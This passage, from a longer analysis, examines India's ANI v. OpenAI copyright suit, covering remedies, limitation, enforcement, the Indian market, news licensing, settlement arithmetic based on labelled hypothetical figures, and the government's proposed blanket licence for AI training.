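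The unjust enrichment claim is weaker if it concerns the same copying as the copyright claim. Section 16 of the Copyright Act says that nobody has copyright "or any similar right" except under the Act. In *Akuate Internet Services v. Star India* (2013), a dispute over live cricket scores, a Division Bench relied on that section to reject claims that went beyond copyright. ANI would need to show that OpenAI wronged it in some way other than copying its reports.

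### Surrender of copies and criminal penalties

Section 58 treats infringing copies, and any "plates" used to make them, as the copyright owner's property. It could support an order to hand over or destroy stored news reports. A publisher might also argue that a model that repeats its works is a plate, because the Act's definition includes a "device" for reproducing copies. But if a model was trained on millions of people's works, each owner could then claim the whole model, which would be absurd. A court would probably read the section more narrowly or order the developer to filter the model's answers.

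The section also spares a defendant from paying for *conversion* (treating someone else's property as its own) if it had reasonable grounds to believe its copies were lawful. Developers can now cite the July ruling as a reason for that belief, at least for copies they made afterwards.

Knowingly infringing copyright is a crime in India. Section 63 of the Copyright Act provides for six months to three years in prison and a fine, and the Act can also make managers responsible for a company's offence. Because a prosecutor would have to prove that the developer knew it was infringing, a prosecution over AI training seems unlikely to succeed while a High Court judge's provisional view is that training is lawful. Section 65A separately makes it a crime to bypass technical protection intending to infringe copyright, which could matter to a publisher with a paywall.

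Publishers that threaten developers with any of these penalties risk being sued themselves. Under section 60, the target of a groundless threat can ask a court to declare that it did not infringe and to award damages for the harm the threat caused. A publisher can avoid this by promptly bringing and pursuing an infringement suit.

### The three-year limit

Other publishers may soon be too late to sue over early copying. A judgment on Indian Kanoon records counsel's submission that Article 88 of the Limitation Act, 1963 allows three years from the date of infringement. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) also gives three years as the usual period. ANI sued in November 2024, early enough to cover copying since November 2021. A publisher suing in December 2026 would ordinarily be too late for copies made before December 2023, which probably include much of GPT-4's training data.

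A publisher that sued late could make two main arguments. Under section 22 of the Limitation Act, a new limitation period begins at every moment while a continuing wrong lasts. Justice Bansal treated electronic storage as reproduction, so the publisher could argue that a developer infringes for as long as it keeps the copies. The developer would answer that it reproduced each work once, when it saved the copy, and that keeping the copy is merely a consequence of that act. The publisher could also invoke section 17, which delays the deadline if the defendant fraudulently concealed the facts, but keeping training data confidential might not be enough to prove fraudulent concealment.

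As in America, a new copy made for a newer model would start its own limitation period, but the publisher would have to prove that the developer made that copy. Waiting for a final decision in ANI's case is therefore risky for publishers whose strongest evidence concerns older models.

### Collecting the money and enforcing the order

A Delhi court can seize a foreign developer's assets in India, but only those that belong to the company it ruled against. ANI sued the American company OpenAI OpCo, so the court ordinarily couldn't seize property that belongs to an Indian subsidiary. Money that Indian customers or payment companies owe OpenAI OpCo would be a better target. The court could order them to pay ANI instead.

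If a developer disobeyed an injunction, the court could seize property or jail the people responsible for up to three months under the Code of Civil Procedure. Executives in California would be hard to reach, but a company that wants to keep selling in India has good reason to comply. In piracy cases, Delhi judges have also ordered internet providers to block websites. Blocking ChatGPT would hurt the users Justice Bansal wanted to protect, so a court would probably consider it only after other measures had failed.

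If the Indian assets were insufficient, ANI would need an American court to recognise the judgment. No treaty between the two countries guarantees recognition, which is governed by state law. California, where OpenAI is based, has a statute that generally requires its courts to recognise final foreign judgments for money. The statute does not cover injunctions, fines or penalties, so it would not apply to an order to delete data or change a model.

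OpenAI might argue that the Delhi court lacked power over it, though it has weakened that argument by defending the merits of the case there. The statute also lets a Californian court refuse to recognise a foreign judgment if the suit breached an agreement to settle the dispute elsewhere. OpenAI could then rely again on the San Francisco clause in its terms of use, which ANI says does not cover its copyright claim.

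Fair use could be a more serious obstacle. American courts may refuse to recognise a judgment that conflicts with fundamental public policy. In *Sarl Louis Feraud International v. Viewfinder* (2007), the federal appeals court in New York told a lower court to consider whether fair use would have protected an American website before enforcing a French copyright judgment against it. In *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2022), the appeals court covering California allowed enforcement of a French award over photographs of Picasso's works after deciding the American publisher's copying was not fair use.

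ANI's chances of enforcing an award of damages in America would therefore depend partly on which copying the damages were for. If they were for answers that copied its reports in Delhi, the American court would face the usual questions about enforcing a foreign judgment. If they were for training overseas, ANI would be asking the court to enforce Indian copyright law against copying that took place in America. OpenAI would have a strong reason to object if American law treated that copying as fair use.

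## How much is at stake commercially in India?

India has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, but foreign AI developers still earn little there. One mid-2026 estimate put their combined Indian revenue at about ₹10 billion, or $111 million at 90 rupees to the dollar. About fifteen licences at the price ANI asked of OpenAI would cost that much. Developers are investing in India because they expect growth, so they have more reason to obey an Indian court than their current revenue alone would give them.

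### Many users, few of them paying

In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) counted more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in India, then its second-largest market after the United States. Prabhjeet Singh, OpenAI's managing director for India, said that by early November the country had become the largest market and its number of users had doubled since January. Singh gave neither the January figure nor a new total, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026), but the doubling might mean close to 200 million users.

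Singh did not say how many Indian users pay, and called turning users into subscribers a challenge. India accounts for roughly 20% of generative AI app downloads but only about 1% of in-app spending, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported in poweredbyai.app's *India’s AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users*. The figures exclude business contracts and subscriptions bought on the web, so India's share of total revenue may be higher.

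Developers have kept prices low or given their products away, as Outlook Business' *AI Giants' India Push* describes.

| Paid plan | Usual price in India | Free offer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Go (OpenAI) | ₹399 a month | 12 months for people who signed up from 4 November 2025 |
| Gemini Pro (Google) | About ₹1,950 a month | Up to 18 months for customers of the telecom company Reliance Jio |
| Perplexity Pro | About ₹17,000 a year | 12 months for customers of the telecom company Airtel |

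The free offers probably reduced revenue at first. Spending inside AI apps in India fell 22% in November 2025 and another 18% in December, just after OpenAI began giving away ChatGPT Go. Perplexity's later results are more encouraging for developers. According to Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026), Perplexity's downloads in India plunged after the Airtel offer ended, but its revenue rose.

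OpenAI now faces the same test. The first free years of ChatGPT Go ended in November 2026, and the plan renews at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). Kanchwala's *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* reports that some users who try to cancel are offered three months at ₹99 a month. Every million subscribers who pay full price would bring in about ₹4.8 billion ($53 million) a year before taxes and app-store fees.

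OpenAI can now also earn money from people in India who never subscribe. In August 2026 it began showing advertisements to adults on the Free and Go plans there, with more than 50 brands due to take part in the first week, Outlook Business reported. By the end of that month, ChatGPT advertising was bringing in money worldwide at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI did not give a figure for India.

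The ₹10 billion estimate comes from a July 2026 report in the Punjabi-language newspaper Punjabi Jagran. The figure covers foreign AI companies together, not OpenAI alone. It may already be too low because it predates the advertisements and the end of the free year.

### Google and Anthropic

Google has far more to lose in India than OpenAI because its older businesses are so large there. Its Indian company reported gross advertising sales of about ₹312 billion in the year to March 2024, roughly thirty times the estimate for all foreign AI companies. Gemini probably adds little revenue directly. Its paid plan costs almost five times as much as ChatGPT Go, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI, Google & Perplexity’s Entry Puts India’s Tech Sovereignty at Risk*, and many Jio customers can still use it for free. But Google also puts AI answers into Search, so a ruling against those answers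 could affect its main source of income.

Anthropic has fewer Indian consumers and depends more on software developers and businesses. India is the second-largest market for its Claude chatbot, according to EMARKETER's *Why Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic are betting big on India*. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that Indians use Claude even more heavily for professional work than people elsewhere do. Anthropic said that month that its Indian revenue had doubled since October 2025, but gave no amount.

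### What ties the developers to India

OpenAI opened its first Indian office in New Delhi and announced two more, in Mumbai and Bengaluru. It hired Singh, the outgoing president of Uber's Indian business, as its first managing director for the country (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI hires Uber India's chief as its first managing director*). Anthropic chose Bengaluru for its office, Asia Times reported. A company can close an office fairly cheaply, so offices are the weakest ties to India. They matter more for the customers and officials that local staff are there to win over.

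OpenAI's agreement with the Tata group, one of India's largest conglomerates, ties it more closely to the country. Tata plans to give ChatGPT Enterprise to its employees over several years, starting with hundreds of thousands at Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), its IT company. OpenAI has also announced partnerships with the payments company PhonePe, the travel site MakeMyTrip and others. If OpenAI left India, it would lose these customers to Google or Anthropic. If it stayed but ignored a judgment, the customers' lawyers would have to ask whether the service might suddenly stop or whether using it carried legal risks.

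OpenAI's government ties are mostly in education so far. In 2025 it announced about half a million free ChatGPT licences for Indian teachers and students, partly through the education ministry. It has since promised more than 100,000 licences to universities and colleges, including public institutions such as the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *India is OpenAI’s biggest student market globally*, reports that more students use ChatGPT in India than anywhere else. The licences bring in little or no money now. OpenAI also wants to handle government work in its Indian data centre, but a ministry could hardly hire the company if it were defying the Delhi High Court.

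OpenAI also plans to sell shares to the public. It would have to disclose serious legal risks in its prospectus, and openly defying a court in its largest market by users would be awkward to explain to investors.

The same ties give developers influence over Indian institutions. Justice Bansal counted harm to ChatGPT's Indian users as a reason to refuse an interim injunction, and that harm would grow with each large employer or university that adopts the service. A developer with a big Indian business has more reason to obey a court order, but it can also argue more strongly against a broad one.

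### Could data centres bring training to India?

OpenAI's stated plans for data centres in India concern the use of finished models, and do not mean that it will train models there. OpenAI will be the first customer of HyperVault, TCS's data-centre business, starting with 100 megawatts of capacity and perhaps reaching 1 gigawatt. It says the centre will let its models "run securely in India", with faster answers and data that stays in the country. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* that customers can also use OpenAI's models through Amazon's Bedrock service, which processes their requests inside India.

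The site would be large enough for some training. Outside estimates put the power needed to train GPT-4 at roughly 20 megawatts, although developers now train their largest models at much bigger sites. OpenAI might find it convenient to adjust a model for Hindi or Tamil on Indian machines. If it copied news reports onto those machines to do so, the copying would take place in India, and publishers could invoke Indian law without relying on Justice Bansal's chain of events.

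OpenAI can avoid that by keeping its training data in America and sending only the finished model to India. A win on overseas training would give it a legal reason to do so, at least if ANI also overturned the finding on fair dealing. The July finding weakens that reason, because if Indian law applies wherever OpenAI trains, moving the work to India adds little copyright risk. OpenAI's argument therefore fits poorly with its promise to help build AI "in India", although cost and the supply of chips and electricity will probably influence its choice of site more than copyright will.

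Google announced a larger investment in October 2025, about $15 billion over five years for a data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam, with the Adani group and Airtel as partners. The hub would be much harder to abandon than an office or a contract for computing capacity. Google trains models across several data centres, so publishers suing it should ask specifically what it does at the Indian site.

### What publishers earn and what they have lost

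Indian newspapers and magazines earned about ₹260 billion in 2024, according to the annual media survey by the accounting firm EY and the industry body FICCI. That is 26 times the estimate for foreign AI companies in India. Most of the publishers' income still came from print, with advertising bringing in roughly twice as much as sales to readers.

News websites are in a weaker position. Most are free to read and depend on advertising, for which they compete with much larger technology companies. Google's and Meta's Indian companies together reported gross advertising sales of about ₹540 billion in the year to March 2024. ChatGPT now shows advertisements in India too, and competes for the same advertisers. This could help a later claimant on fair dealing, because those advertisements had not begun when Justice Bansal had to consider whether OpenAI's use competed with ANI.

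ANI is less exposed to falling web traffic than a newspaper site because it sells mainly to other media companies. It is best known for the video it supplies to television channels. Chatbots could still hurt ANI indirectly if they drew readers away from its subscribers and those subscribers then spent less on news agencies. The Caravan, an Indian magazine, reported that ANI had revenue of about ₹682 million and a profit of about ₹99 million in the year to March 2018.

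The best measurements of lost traffic come from outside India:

- The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of Google searches that showed an AI summary, against 15% of searches without one.
- Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers, found that Google sent about a third less search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites worldwide in November 2025 than a year earlier.

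Neither result proves that AI answers caused the whole fall. The searches that produce AI summaries may be ones for which people don't need to open a page anyway, and Google changes its ranking of news sites for other reasons.

Industry warnings are weaker evidence. Media executives surveyed by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the end of 2025 forecast that search traffic would fall by more than 40% within three years. The Digital News Publishers Association told the Delhi court that OpenAI's conduct endangered its members' copyrights, but neither it nor ANI gave the court a measured loss.

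Even a well-documented fall in Indian traffic would mostly support a claim about the answers that chatbots and search engines give, rather than about training. Readers stay away from a news site because they have already read the news in one of those answers, often one based on pages fetched from the web that day. The direct loss from training is the licence fee the publisher did not receive.

### ANI's price against Indian revenue

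ANI asked OpenAI for $7.5 million. To compare that with what OpenAI earns in India, it is necessary to assume that:

- the price was for one year;
- the ₹10 billion estimate is accurate and also covers one year;
- OpenAI earns between half and all of that amount;
- a dollar is worth 90 rupees;
- twenty Indian publishers would each receive the same fee as ANI.

| | OpenAI earns half | OpenAI earns all |
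|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Indian revenue | $56 million | $111 million |
| ANI's fee as a share of it | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Twenty such fees ($150 million) as a share of it | 270% | 135% |

OpenAI could afford ANI's price from its Indian revenue, but not twenty fees of that size. This gives some support to Justice Bansal's view that developers could not afford to build a model if they needed licences from many sources. Book publishers and record labels would also want payment, and OpenAI has to cover its computing costs from the same revenue.

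The result depends heavily on how many Indians start paying. About 2.8 million subscribers, less than 3% of the users OpenAI counted in February, would bring in $150 million a year at ₹399 a month. A few months of renewals could change these percentages substantially.

Worldwide revenue may also be a better comparison than Indian revenue, because OpenAI trains a model once and sells it around the world, so a licence to train on ANI's reports helps it earn money everywhere. Twenty fees would equal 15% of ChatGPT's annualised worldwide revenue from advertising alone, as of August. But publishers in other countries could ask for payment on the same terms, which would raise the total well beyond $150 million.

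The least realistic assumption is probably that twenty publishers would each get ANI's price of $7.5 million. At 90 rupees to the dollar, that is ₹675 million, almost as much as ANI's revenue in the year to March 2018. OpenAI never agreed to pay it, and a small regional newspaper could hardly expect as much as a national news agency. If the average fee were $1 million, licences for all twenty would cost $20 million, or 18% to 36% of the Indian revenue assumed for OpenAI.

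## How does the dispute affect publishers' power to obtain paid licences?

The dispute has so far made it harder for Indian publishers to charge for AI training. A developer has little reason to pay for permission it may not need, and Justice Bansal's provisional view is that OpenAI did not need ANI's permission. If OpenAI also wins on territorial reach, Indian copyright law will give publishers very little to bargain with over models trained abroad. They can still sell current news and paywalled pages, which an old copy of their website cannot provide.

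### ANI's licence offer

ANI tried to sell OpenAI a licence before it sued. In a letter dated 3 October 2024, it offered all the digital news, video and photographs it owned or controlled for $7.5 million. The two companies did not reach a deal, and the suit came before the Delhi High Court less than seven weeks after the letter.

ANI itself filed the letter in support of its plaint. The letter was consistent with its complaint, recorded by the Delhi High Court, that OpenAI had "consciously opted not to compensate" it while paying similar news organisations. But OpenAI's counsel argued that by naming a price, ANI had shown that money could compensate for its loss. Adarsh Ramanujan, the court adviser who had supported ANI on territorial reach, made a similar point about ANI's demand that OpenAI take a licence. Justice Bansal agreed, calling ANI's claim "quantifiable", and gave this as one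 of his reasons for refusing the injunction.

The reasoning is fair to ANI, which had offered to sell roughly what it says OpenAI took, but it would be less fair as a general rule. A licence sets terms as well as a price, such as how long the developer may use the works, whether it must credit the publisher, and what happens to the copies when the contract ends. ANI's contracts let subscribers use its reports commercially but forbid them to syndicate the reports. If a court awarded ANI the licence fee as damages, ANI would get the money without that control.

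The US Supreme Court held in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, that an owner's willingness to sell licences does not automatically rule out an injunction. Justice Bansal did not treat ANI's offer as decisive either, but publishers that offer licences can still expect their letters to be quoted in court.

If that publisher names a price, the developer can use the letter to oppose an injunction and to argue that damages should not exceed that price. If it doesn't, it is unlikely to get a deal, and it will have less evidence of what its works are worth if it later has to prove its loss. It will also find it harder to show that a market for training licences exists, which is ANI's most promising argument on fairness.

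Losing the chance of an injunction also lowers the price a publisher can negotiate. Suppose, hypothetically, that an ordinary licence costs $2 million and that removing the publisher's works from a service would cost the developer $30 million. A publisher that could get an injunction might demand almost $30 million. One that could get only damages would struggle to get much more than $2 million, and the developer could keep using the works for years before paying. Courts have good reason to avoid the higher price, because it would reflect the cost of disruption rather than the value of the works. But limiting publishers to damages gives developers a reason to copy works before negotiating a licence.

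A publisher can reduce the risk by offering a narrower licence. ANI quoted one price for everything it had. If a letter instead offered one year's use of live news in chatbot answers, with credit and deletion terms, and expressly excluded training, it would be weak evidence of what a training licence is worth. The publisher could also make a settlement offer "without prejudice", meaning that neither side may use it as evidence. Section 21 of the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, India's evidence statute, protects admissions made on that condition, but it probably would not protect an ordinary sales letter sent before any dispute began.

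### What developers have bought from publishers

ANI pointed to OpenAI's licences with the Financial Times, the Associated Press (AP) and Condé Nast as proof that OpenAI pays for news when it wants to. The judgment does not include the terms of these licences, but the companies' announcements and press reports contain some details of these and similar deals.

| Licence | Training | Use in answers | Reported price |
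|---|---|---|---|
| AP and OpenAI (2023) | Part of AP's text archive | Not announced | Undisclosed |
| Financial Times and OpenAI (2024) | Archived articles | Summaries, quotations and links | Undisclosed |
| Condé Nast and OpenAI (2024) | Not announced | Material from its magazines | Undisclosed |
| News Corp and OpenAI (2024) | A broad permission to improve OpenAI's products | Current and archived articles | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits |
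| The New York Times and Amazon (2025) | Yes | Summaries and short extracts | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Agence France-Presse (AFP) and Mistral (2025) | No | News stories | Undisclosed |

Neither reported price is broken down to show how much is for training. News Corp's works out at about $50 million a year for a group that includes The Wall Street Journal and The Times of London. If ANI's fee was for one year, the agency was asking for 15% of that amount. The New York Times sold Amazon a licence while suing OpenAI, so a publisher can sue one developer while licensing to another.

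A developer needs a huge stock of text to train a model, but it can copy that text once and keep it, and each publisher's contribution is small. Live retrieval requires a constant supply of new reports, because yesterday's cricket score is of little use to someone asking about today's match. A retrieval licence can therefore bring in money every year, even from a developer that has finished training its model.

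AFP is the closest comparison to ANI because both are news agencies. AFP's agreement with the French developer Mistral allows Mistral to use AFP stories in its chatbot's answers but not to train its models. Mistral would have the same reason to buy that service even if the law let it train on AFP's archive for free. Similarly, a victory for OpenAI on overseas training would not change its need for fresh Indian news.

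A developer may not need to buy news from ANI, because its chatbot can take an election result from a newspaper or from the Press Trust of India, ANI's main rival. Indian courts also have not settled when a developer needs permission to retrieve content for a chatbot's answers. ANI would have to persuade a developer to pay for speed, reliability, video or the right to quote at length. Gopa Menon, co-founder of the company theblurr, similarly said in exchange4media's *OpenAI vs ANI* (2026) that leverage now "comes from differentiation, not just ownership."

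#### Indian publishers

Google provides the clearest public example of a developer paying an Indian publisher. In December 2025 it included The Times of India in a paid pilot with news publishers around the world, which tested AI features in Google News such as article summaries and audio briefings. Google did not present the pilot as a licence to train models.

The July judgment names no Indian publisher with a licence from OpenAI. exchange4media wrote the day after the ruling that OpenAI had deals with selected news organisations internationally, while other publishers remained outside the negotiations. Indian publishers may have private agreements, since a developer that pays one newspaper has good reason not to tell the others.

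Small publishers may also struggle to obtain paid licences, because negotiating with them may cost a developer more than their works are worth to it. Broadband India Forum told the court that developers would need a separate licence from every news agency, newspaper and magazine, and Justice Bansal shared this concern.

Publishers could sell a joint licence through a trade body, so that a developer would sign one contract, but Indian law makes this difficult. The Copyright Act generally allows only registered copyright societies to run a business licensing other owners' works, and price agreements between rivals may breach competition law. The government's proposal for statutory royalties would replace much of the bargaining over licences with a fee set by a public body.

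### Blocking crawlers and charging for access

A publisher can also block a developer's crawlers. The simplest method is a robots.txt file, which lists the pages crawlers should avoid. Crawlers can ignore the file, but a publisher can set its server to refuse their requests. OpenAI uses separate crawlers for training and for search, so a newspaper can block the first and still appear in ChatGPT's search results. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, began testing a system that charges AI crawlers for each page they fetch.

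AZB & Partners advise content owners to treat paywalls and crawler blockers as "a practical first line of defence". The firm thinks courts are unlikely to grant an interim injunction to an owner that has not used them and cannot show a loss. This is good advice after the July ruling, but a free news site that added a paywall would lose many of the readers who bring in its advertising income.

Google has long used the same crawler for ordinary search results and for the AI answers in its search engine, so a newspaper that blocked the crawler would lose visitors from both. A publisher that depends on search traffic therefore has much less power over Google than over OpenAI.

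#### ANI's failure to block OpenAI

Justice Bansal recorded as admitted that ANI could have blocked OpenAI from its website, and found that it had not. But CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC* reports that ANI sought to have its domain blocked in October 2024. Both could be true if ANI asked OpenAI not to access its site but did not change the site's own settings.

ANI's failure to block access to its website was relevant to interim relief because ANI was asking for urgent protection that it could partly have provided for itself. It should matter much less at trial, because a copier ordinarily needs permission even if the owner has done nothing to keep copiers out. Section 52(1)(a), the fair dealing provision OpenAI relies on, contains no rule that an owner loses its rights by leaving a website open. The judge discussed blocking only when weighing the harm that an injunction would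 prevent or cause.

#### OpenAI's block on ANI

At the first hearing in November 2024, OpenAI's counsel told the Delhi High Court that the company had blocklisted ANI's domain, aninews.in, that October and would exclude it from future training. OpenAI later told Justice Bansal that it had also blocked the site from ChatGPT's search function.

The block on ANI's website gave ANI part of what it wanted from the suit, but it weakened ANI's position in selling a licence. OpenAI had shown that it could run and improve ChatGPT without fetching anything from the site, which makes a fee of $7.5 million harder to justify. The block may have made little difference to OpenAI because many newspapers republish ANI's reports. ANI anticipated this and also asked the court to disable ChatGPT's access to works published by ANI's subscribers.

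When ANI renews its subscribers' contracts, it could also require them to block OpenAI. Some would probably want a discount in return, because they could lose readers who find their sites through ChatGPT. ANI would gain from the clause only if it could earn more from AI licences than the discounts cost, and the clause would work poorly unless most subscribers accepted it.

#### What blocking cannot undo

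A block does not delete copies that a developer has made. The October 2024 block came too late to affect GPT-4 or GPT-4o, whose training data ended earlier. OpenAI told the court that ANI's domain was excluded from future training, but the order does not record a promise to delete reports it had already stored. ANI also cannot recall copies that developers have taken from web archives.

Blocking therefore helps a publisher sell access to new work. To get paid for past copying, the publisher needs a legal claim that the developer takes seriously, and the value of that claim depends heavily on whether the court grants the ruling OpenAI now wants.

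### How much could the training claim add to a settlement?

A calculation with invented odds shows how the two legal questions affect the price. Suppose that ANI's training claim is worth $7.5 million, the fee in its letter. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that Indian law applies to the training and, independently, a 40% chance that the fair dealing defence fails.

ANI has to win on both territorial reach and fair dealing. Its chance of doing so is 50% × 40%, or 20%, so the claim's *expected value* (the possible award multiplied by the chance of getting it) is $1.5 million. If the court confirms territorial reach, ANI only has to win on fair dealing, so its chance rises to 40% and the expected value doubles to $3 million. If the court denies reach, the value falls to zero, however weak the fair dealing defence is.

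Legal costs give both sides a reason to settle. Suppose that finishing the case would cost ANI $0.5 million and OpenAI $1 million, and that each side pays its own costs. While reach is undecided, ANI should accept anything above $1 million, the expected award minus its costs, and OpenAI should pay anything up to $2.5 million, the expected award plus its costs. They could settle anywhere between those figures.

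The case would also set a precedent, which is worth different amounts to each side. Suppose that:

- winning at trial would bring ANI another $3 million in licences from other developers;
- losing at trial would cost OpenAI another $20 million in payments to other publishers;
- settling with ANI would cost OpenAI another $5 million, because some of those publishers would ask for similar deals.

| | Reach undecided | Reach confirmed | Reach denied |
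|---|---|---|---|
| ANI's chance of winning | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| Expected award | $1.5 million | $3 million | $0 |
| Least ANI should accept, counting legal costs | $1 million | $2.5 million | ANI drops the training claim |
| Most OpenAI should pay, counting legal costs | $2.5 million | $4 million | Nothing |
| Least ANI should accept, also counting precedent | $1.6 million | $3.7 million | ANI drops the training claim |
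| Most OpenAI should pay, also counting precedent | $1.5 million | $7 million | Nothing |

When the effect of precedent is counted, ANI and OpenAI cannot settle while reach is undecided, because ANI wants at least $1.6 million and OpenAI will pay no more than $1.5 million. If the court confirms reach, they can settle for anything between $3.7 million and $7 million. OpenAI would then be twice as likely to lose at trial, and a loss would be expensive well beyond ANI's case.

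These results depend on the invented figures. If OpenAI could keep a settlement confidential and so reduce its cost from $5 million to $2 million, it could pay ANI up to $4.5 million even while reach was undecided. This is one reason developers often keep the terms of their licences secret.

The example's $7.5 million is a generous estimate of ANI's likely award, because the offer covered more than written reports. However, ANI's chance of winning on both legal questions is higher than 20% if judges who side with publishers on territory also tend to side with them on fair dealing.

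A real ruling would also be less final than the one in the example, because the Division Bench is reviewing provisional findings. The zero in the example applies only to the training claim under Indian law. ANI could still pursue its claim over ChatGPT's answers in Delhi or sue over training in the United States, where Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion.

A settlement could hurt other publishers even if ANI gained from it. If ANI settled and withdrew its appeal, it would no longer be asking the Division Bench to reverse the fair dealing finding, but OpenAI might still pursue its own challenge on reach. Other publishers would then need their own case to contest fair dealing, and by then they might have lost the finding on reach, which helps them.

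### Has the case weakened publishers or given them leverage?

Several lawyers think the July ruling weakened publishers. Bhalla and Singhal, of the law firm Ahlawat & Associates, write that it "effectively reduces the pressure on AI platforms" to buy licences from Indian publishers, at least until the final judgment. Soumya Singh, of the firm Thistle&Law, told exchange4media that publishers now have to prove market harm, reproduction of their wording or unfair substitution, rather than merely object to developers taking in their works. Alay Razvi, of Accord Juris, agreed that publishers need concrete proof but stressed that the ruling is not a final precedent.

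Some publishers have used the litigation to seek payment. Pranav Gupta, general secretary of the Federation of Indian Publishers, told Reuters in January 2025 that if OpenAI did not want to license books from the federation's members, it should delete the data it had used for training and explain how it would compensate them. ANI's decision to offer a licence and then ask for an injunction fits the same approach. Both relied on the threat that a court might order OpenAI to stop using the works or delete them.

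The July ruling made the threat of an interim injunction much less credible. A publisher now has little prospect of getting one if it has no evidence of lost business and a licence price has already been proposed. It can still threaten to seek damages, but under that ruling OpenAI would owe nothing for training even if Indian law applied.

The lawyers' view therefore better describes bargaining over training at present, but the bargaining position could change quickly. If ANI's appeal overturned the fair dealing finding, and the finding that Indian law reaches overseas training survived, OpenAI and other foreign developers would face a serious risk from Indian training claims for the first time. That possibility gives developers some reason to buy licences now, while they are cheap. A publisher that doubts Indian law reaches overseas training has a reason to sell before the Division Bench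 rules, while one that expects ANI to win on both points has a reason to wait.

The three-year limit on suing continues to run while a publisher waits. A publisher that wants to keep negotiating could ask the developer to promise in writing not to rely on the time spent in talks. Indian law may not enforce such a promise, since section 3 of the Limitation Act, 1963 requires courts to dismiss late claims even if the defendant does not object. A publisher relying on older training copies may therefore have to sue first and negotiate afterwards, as ANI is now in a position to do.

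## Would the Indian government's licensing proposal make the court ruling matter less?

The ruling would matter less if Parliament made developers pay for selling AI products in India, because where OpenAI keeps its servers would then have little effect on whether it owed Indian publishers money. If the duty to pay depended instead on copying works for training, OpenAI's argument about territory would matter as much as it does now. The proposal is still a working paper, and the committee behind it is months late with the next part.

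### What the working paper proposes

The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which administers India's copyright law, published *One Nation One License One Payment* on 8 December 2025. A committee that the department had formed that April recommended a mandatory blanket licence, under which developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed. Owners could not refuse, but developers would owe them a royalty. The committee rejected a broad expansion of fair dealing and an exception for commercial text and data mining, according to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*. It also rejected the voluntary licensing that creators favoured, as the European Commission's IP Helpdesk notes in *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025).

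The lawful-access condition would protect a paywalled newspaper better than it would protect ANI, whose website is free to read. LexisNexis' *DPIIT committee on AI and copyright suggests compromise position on data mining* (2025) reports that publishers would have no way to opt out for content freely available online.

The money would pass through several bodies:

1. A committee appointed by the government sets the royalty as a percentage of the developer's gross global revenue from the AI system, and reviews it every three years.
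2. Once the developer starts earning money from the system, it pays a new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT).
3. The developer also files a form describing its training data, which CRCAT uses to divide the money between classes of work, such as text and music.
4. Copyright societies and similar organisations, each responsible for one class, pay the owners who have registered works with them, including owners who are not members.

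Copyright owners and AI developers would each have one representative on the rate committee. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law & Regulation's *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* objects that this leaves the rate to the government, and proposes a committee with equal numbers from each side and one official to break ties. Courts could review the rate, according to the official announcement reproduced by TaxTMI.

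Developers would also owe royalties for works they had already used in training, but the owners of those works would lose most of their right to sue over that use.

### A duty to pay for training, or for selling?

The basis of the duty to pay matters more to foreign developers than the rate does. The proposal would charge a percentage of global revenue once a system earns money. Those terms determine how much a developer pays and when, but not whether a company that trains in Texas and sells in Delhi has to pay at all.

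The Cyril Shroff Centre at Jindal Global Law School thinks a developer that copies and stores works outside India would owe nothing under the proposal. A statutory licence permits acts that would otherwise infringe copyright, and the Indian Act covers only infringement in India, so such a developer would not need the licence. On this view, only companies that copy works in India would have to pay, and the rest could keep their servers abroad and still sell to Indians.

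That reasoning is close to OpenAI's in the Delhi High Court. The Centre supports it with a 2013 order in the *Blueberry* suit, made before the Division Bench restored Amazon as a defendant. The Centre also wrote its comments before Justice Bansal's July ruling. If his finding on territorial reach stands, a developer that took works from India and stored them in America could need the licence after all. So if the duty to pay were based on training, the ruling would help decide which foreign companies owed money.

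Parliament could avoid the question of where training took place by making payment a condition of offering a generative AI service in India, because selling to customers in Delhi is conduct in India.

| Developer | Duty based on copying in India | Duty based on selling in India |
|---|---|---|
| Trains in Texas, sells in India | Pays nothing, if OpenAI is right about territory | Pays |
| Trains in Bengaluru, sells in India | Pays | Pays |
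| Trains in Bengaluru, sells only abroad | Pays | Pays nothing |
| Indian company that trains in Singapore, sells in India | Pays nothing, if OpenAI is right about territory | Pays |

A duty based on sales would also treat Indian developers and their foreign competitors alike.

The licensing proposal would leave some cross-border questions open. An Indian statute cannot authorise copying in Texas, so OpenAI could pay the Indian royalty and still face an American suit over the same news reports. Parliament would also have to decide whether foreign authors get a share of the royalties. The Berne Convention generally requires member countries to give foreign authors the same copyright protection as domestic authors, so a scheme that paid only Indian authors would be easier to defend as a tax than as a copyright royalty.

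From 2020, India charged foreign e-commerce companies a levy of 2% on their sales to Indian customers. The United States threatened tariffs in response, and India abolished the levy in 2024. Unlike that levy, the working paper's royalty would also take a share of what a developer earns outside India.

### What a developer might pay

Because the rate committee would set the percentage later, any example has to assume one. Suppose that:

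- the rate is 1%;
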